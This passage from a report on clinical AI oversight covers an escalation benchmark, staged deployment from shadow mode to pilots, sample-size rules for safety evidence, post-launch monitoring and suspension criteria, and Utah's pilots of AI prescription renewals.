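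The main results cover 320 of the cases, 100 of which required escalation. Five small open models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even though the researchers had told them that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The best of them, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of complete cases but only 78% of those with conflicting information and 69% of those with a missing fact. A hospital would therefore do better to check for a missing kidney result with a simple database rule than to rely on such a model to detect it.

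The models often identified the danger but chose too weak a response. In one case, the request was to give a patient potassium. The morning's blood test showed low potassium, but a newer test showed high potassium, with a note that the sample might be damaged. Extra potassium can be fatal if the level is already high. Gemma-3-4B identified this danger in its stated reason but abstained, with 95% confidence, when it should have escalated. In a hospital, nobody gets a call after an abstention unless the pathway requires one.

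Zheng and colleagues then added a program that searched the text for phrases suggesting risk, conflict or missing information and could override the model. Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations fell from 32 to 24 out of 100, while its unnecessary ones rose from 4 to 16 out of 220. The weighted error total falls from 164 to 136 if a missed escalation counts five times as much as an unnecessary one, but rises from 36 to 40 if the two count equally.

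The program was also fragile. It recognised all 30 test phrases it had rules for, but none of the 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". In another case, it wrongly detected a numb arm in the words "pharmacy, lot number", which contain the letters "arm" and "numb".

This benchmark directly tests the choice to escalate, but it involved no reviewer, queue or patient. One researcher decided which action was correct in each case, and no clinician checked these decisions. Zheng and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models, so the miss rates may be much higher than those of the systems a hospital would buy in 2026.

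### Testing the default

None of these studies tested what happens when a reviewer fails to answer. A hospital can test this before any real patient depends on the pathway. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, it could enter an invented patient with no kidney result, ask the pharmacist to ignore the message, and see whether the senior doctor gets a call and whether the software releases the injection.

Once the system is live, the hospital can count how many escalated cases go to the default because nobody reviewed them. If the figure is 2% by day and 40% at night, the hospital doesn't really have a night-time reviewer, even if someone is on the rota. It then needs to find one, flag fewer cases or suspend the system at night.

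## Introducing a system in stages, and when confirmation can be relaxed

A hospital can limit the harm from a poor system by introducing it in stages, starting where its mistakes can't affect patients. The usual order is a test on past records, shadow mode on live cases, a small supervised pilot and then wider advisory use. Some developers and regulators want to add a later stage in which clinicians confirm fewer cases or none.

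### Past records

A test on past records is quick because the hospital already knows the outcomes. In a few days, the hospital can compare products, choose a threshold and check whether accuracy is worse for older patients. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that used AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for such tests. The leaders used "validation" to mean different things, from checking that the workflow ran to tracking accuracy and bias over time.

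Old records can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a nurse takes blood at noon and the laboratory reports the result at 3 p.m., but the result is recorded under noon. A test of what the model would have advised at 1 p.m. then gives the model a result that no live system would have had.

The lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues used 100 cases that the researchers picked for their difficulty, and in 74 of them the guidelines gave no clear recommendation. These cases suit a test of hard decisions, but a hospital can't tell from them how the tool would perform on its usual patients. The researchers call for prospective studies of treatment decisions, workload and patient care.

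Researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025 to a registered prospective trial, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. They found three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission.

### Shadow mode

Running the system silently on live cases exposes problems that testing on old records misses. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. No patient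 received worse care because of the errors, since no clinician had seen the predictions.

A silent trial has to run until it includes enough sick patients. If 2% of patients have the disease, 500 patients will include about 10 who do. A system that finds 8 of the 10 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100 in a trial of 5,000 patients, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

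Treatment can also distort the results. Suppose the software silently flags sepsis at 10 a.m. and a doctor who has noticed the same signs gives antibiotics at 10:30. The patient may never develop full sepsis, and the correct warning will then look like a false alarm in the log. Advice on treatment is even harder to evaluate, because nobody learns what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. Reviewers have to judge the advice from the record.

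Shadow mode shows how accurate the system is on local patients and how many alerts it would produce, but not how clinicians would react to them. It also raises an ethical problem, because some of the warnings hidden from clinicians will be right. Before the trial starts, a hospital should decide whether anyone will review the most serious warnings and call the ward, even though each call would let the system influence care during the trial.

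### A small supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few clinicians see the advice while somebody watches for problems. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues (2022), covers this early stage of live evaluation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists it as a reporting standard for clinical AI, along with TRIPOD+AI for developing and validating prediction models and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials.

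DECIDE-AI lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones for researchers to report. These include who used the system and what training they had, how often they departed from its recommendations and why, what errors occurred, and how the researchers changed the system during the study. With these details, a reader can tell whether a good result came from the software or from an expert working alongside it. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and doesn't set a minimum standard for results, so a pilot could meet every item and still have gone badly.

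Pilots are useful for finding practical faults, such as the badly timed alerts that Penda discovered in early versions of AI Consult. They are less useful for predicting habits, because volunteers tend to be keener than their colleagues and everyone behaves differently while the tool is new. Emergency doctors' use of SHAKED more than halved over four weeks, so a one-week pilot would have overestimated how much they would keep using it.

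A pilot is also a good time to teach clinicians how the system fails. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests simulations that use real examples of AI getting worse, including Epic's sepsis model.

### How many clean cases are enough

A pilot of 100 cases without a harmful output sounds reassuring, but it rules out less than one might think. If the true rate of harmful outputs is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

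(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases with no harmful output seen | Upper limit if reviewers detect every harmful output | Upper limit if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The limit is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. If reviewers see one harmful output, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% after 250 cases.

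If reviewers detect only a share *s* of harmful outputs, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), as the last column shows. Reviewers who see the system's answer before judging the case are likely to miss some errors, for reasons shown in experiments on automation bias. A hospital can have a second reviewer judge a sample of cases without seeing the advice, or measure *s* using cases where it knows the system's answer is wrong.

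The rule also fails when the cases don't represent later patients. Suppose 250 clean cases include only five patients with severe kidney disease. For those patients the upper limit is 45%, so the hospital knows almost nothing about how the system performs for them. The count also misses harm that appears months later, after the reviewers have closed the case.

A hospital also can't restart the count after each failure until it gets a clean run. A system that gives harmful advice in 1% of cases has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without giving any, so with enough restarts it will eventually pass by luck.

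### What to monitor in advisory use

Wider use includes enough patients to reveal rarer harms and shows whether results from one ward hold on others. It can't show whether the system improves patients' outcomes unless some clinicians or wards continue without it. A hospital that introduces the system ward by ward can randomize the order, then compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

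*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because patients, devices and coding systems change. The figures in the next table are invented.

| What the hospital tracks | Warning sign | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by patient group | 92% overall but 74% in dialysis patients | The model learned from too few such patients |
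| Overrides, with reasons | "Patient no longer takes this drug" 40 times in a month | The software reads an outdated medication list |
| Acceptance of known-wrong test cases | A rise from 20% to 45% | Clinicians have stopped checking |
| Time per review | A fall in the median from 50 seconds to 8 | Clinicians have stopped checking, or know the screen better |
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model overnight | Earlier results may no longer apply |

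A large drop in accuracy for one group of patients can have little effect on overall accuracy. If dialysis patients make up a tenth of cases and accuracy for them falls from 74% to 54%, overall accuracy falls only from 92% to 90%.

The most direct way for a hospital to check whether confirmation still works is to enter invented patients with advice known to be wrong and count how often clinicians accept it. Orders for these patients must not be able to reach the pharmacy, and staff should know in advance that test cases will appear. The result also gives an estimate of *s* for the rule above, although clinicians may check more carefully when they suspect a test.

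When the supplier changes the model, the hospital can rerun a stored set of cases and compare the answers. If many answers differ, it makes sense to return to shadow mode for a while. None of these measures shows whether patients benefit, so IHI, a US organisation that works on healthcare quality, recommends linking the AI's predictions to what later happens to patients, even though this takes work.

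Many hospitals do much less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after launch, and most of those had no continuous way to detect a decline in performance. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's headline goes further than this finding, because a hospital may have a mechanism that its researchers did not describe, particularly if they published soon after launch. His summary also does not name the review, which makes the claim hard to check.

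The guidance that developers follow also has gaps. Evans (2026) writes that the many frameworks and reporting guidelines for this kind of software are limited in how they cover the involvement of health professionals. One review that Evans cites found that guidance on medical AI contained very little about engaging the people affected. A team could therefore follow its chosen guideline closely and still hear little from the people who use the system every day.

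The amount of monitoring work is another obstacle. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. If each took four hours a month to monitor, Inova would need 280 hours a month now, and at least 48 more with each month's additions. Mount Sinai in New York has a separate assurance laboratory that tests its higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards.

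### When to suspend the system

A hospital should write down its conditions for suspension before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to protect. They could include the following:

- A patient comes to serious harm after a clinician follows the advice, and nobody has yet explained why.
- Accuracy in any monitored patient group falls below a set limit.
- Clinicians accept more than a set share of the known-wrong test cases.
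- The supplier changes the model and the hospital has not repeated its tests.
- A data feed fails, so that the model works from old laboratory results.
- Reviewers leave more than a set share of escalated cases unanswered.

Someone with the authority to switch the system off needs to be on duty at every hour. The hospital can return the system to shadow mode, which protects patients while evidence about the fault is still being logged. The hospital can also suspend only part of the system, such as advice for dialysis patients.

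### Whether clinicians can still work without it

Suspending the system is safe only if clinicians can do the work without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists this ability among its conditions for meaningful oversight, along with the time and authority to reject the system's output.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this ability declines. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

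| | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the marks searched less carefully without them.

The study was observational, so it can't establish this. It compared different patients before and after, and those in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Workload could also have changed. The doctors were experienced and used one kind of software, and the study did not follow patients to see whether missed adenomas became cancers. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then have all of them work without it.

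Other evidence of deskilling is mostly opinion. TechTarget's *Survey*, an article about a March 2026 poll of 355 US physicians and nurses, reports that 74% expected loss of skill to be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. A hospital that shares this concern could schedule regular sessions without the software and compare each doctor's results over time.

If doctors' skills do decline, confirmation becomes a weaker check the longer a system is in use, even if the software never changes. This doesn't settle whether to relax confirmation, because doctors may lose more practice if they stop seeing routine cases altogether than if they confirm AI advice all day.

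### Utah's prescription renewals

The US state of Utah is testing a regulator's plan to reduce confirmation. In January 2026 it approved a 12-month pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

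Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's commentary, says a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may prescribe in that class on its own. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, supports the outline of this plan. It describes three phases and says the pilot was still in Phase 1, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, but it does not mention the figure of 250.

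The first published results suggest why that authorisation matters. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those proposals, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. In the other cases the AI wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. Physicians thought this caution justified 69% of the time and excessive 31% of the time. For 1,000 requests, that gives:

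| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI wanted more information | 193 | 87 |

Without confirmation, the AI would have sent out 65 renewals that a physician objected to. Few of these may have been dangerous. The office says Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported as carrying between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the update doesn't give the number of renewals, so a reader can't use the absence of reported incidents to calculate an upper limit on their rate. Before the launch, Doctronic had said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Agreement on treatment plans is a different measure from agreement on renewals, which is a reason not to use one as evidence for the other.

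Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI's acceptances and denials. The company must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. These powers are useful, but the state depends on the company for most of its evidence, and the agreement refers to Doctronic's "in-house" physicians.

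Utah has since approved further pilots, including one from Nolla Health that lets an AI prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who have not had them before. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes its stages. A physician must check every prescription before release for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than a company's own checks.

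### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that waiting for a doctor also harms patients. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets may go without them while a request waits in a queue. Dan Liljenquist, an executive at the health system Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). An AI is available at night and in several languages, and Doctronic's prescription renewals cost the patient $4.

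Confirmation may also add little to a simple, repetitive task. A doctor who approves sixty renewals in an hour has one minute for each. If doctors mostly click through, patients wait for approval from someone who has barely checked the renewal. With a very accurate AI, confirmation could even add errors. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports law professor Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians can't provide the careful oversight current rules expect, and that hospitals and regulators should give them clear and limited roles. A doctor who reviewed only the six most doubtful renewals in that hour could spend ten minutes on each.

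Most of the benefits are still only expected. Utah's office says it does not yet have robust evidence of them, because it plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

### The case for keeping confirmation

Opponents say a renewal is a clinical decision, not paperwork. ICT&health cites researchers at Harvard Law School and commentators in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who point out that the prescriber has to consider the patient's current health, side effects and sometimes recent laboratory results. A patient who feels well may not know that their kidney function has worsened, and so can't tell the AI.

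Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern dated April 20, 2026, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. In May the state also considered whether to require access to the patient's electronic record from an in-person provider. *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) weighs the advantages of that access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for judging the AI against current practice, although poor information in ordinary care is also a reason to improve both.

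Prescribers mostly agree with the board. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, 23.5% supported autonomous refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported them for patients with complex conditions. For new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less. The researchers recruited the 136 prescribers through email lists, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession, and prescribers have a stake in the answer. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, and in it a physician could veto the algorithm's prescriptions.

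Sampling is a weak substitute for confirmation because it measures errors without stopping most of them. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them harmful on average, and physicians review a random 10% afterwards. On average, the sample contains one of the ten harmful renewals, and the patient may already have taken the drug. In 37% of months, the sample contains none. If reviewers also miss half of the harmful renewals they see, they find none in 61% of months. Reviewing the sample before those renewals are issued would at least protect the patients in it.

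### What would justify fewer confirmations

The two sides disagree more on principle than they need to about particular drugs. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a framework, released in October 2026, that would let an AI's clinical authority grow with evidence and continue only while its performance holds up. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and that he doubts it can meet the high standards this would require. These positions are compatible, but they leave open how much evidence is enough.

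Under the 3/*n* rule, if physicians check 250 renewals and find none harmful, the true rate of harm could still be up to 1.2%, or 1,200 patients in every 100,000. Many people would accept that rate for dry skin from an acne cream, but hardly anyone would accept it for a serious bleed from a blood thinner. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, physicians would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding a harmful one, and to show that it is below one in 10,000, about 30,000. Requiring the same 250 renewals for every class of drug is therefore hard to defend.

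The regulator also needs to know how often doctors approve harmful renewals and how many patients are harmed by late renewals. If doctors working under ordinary pressure approve a harmful renewal in 2% of cases, an AI with a limit of 1.2% would be an improvement. If their rate is 0.1%, 250 clean cases are far too few to show that the AI is as safe.
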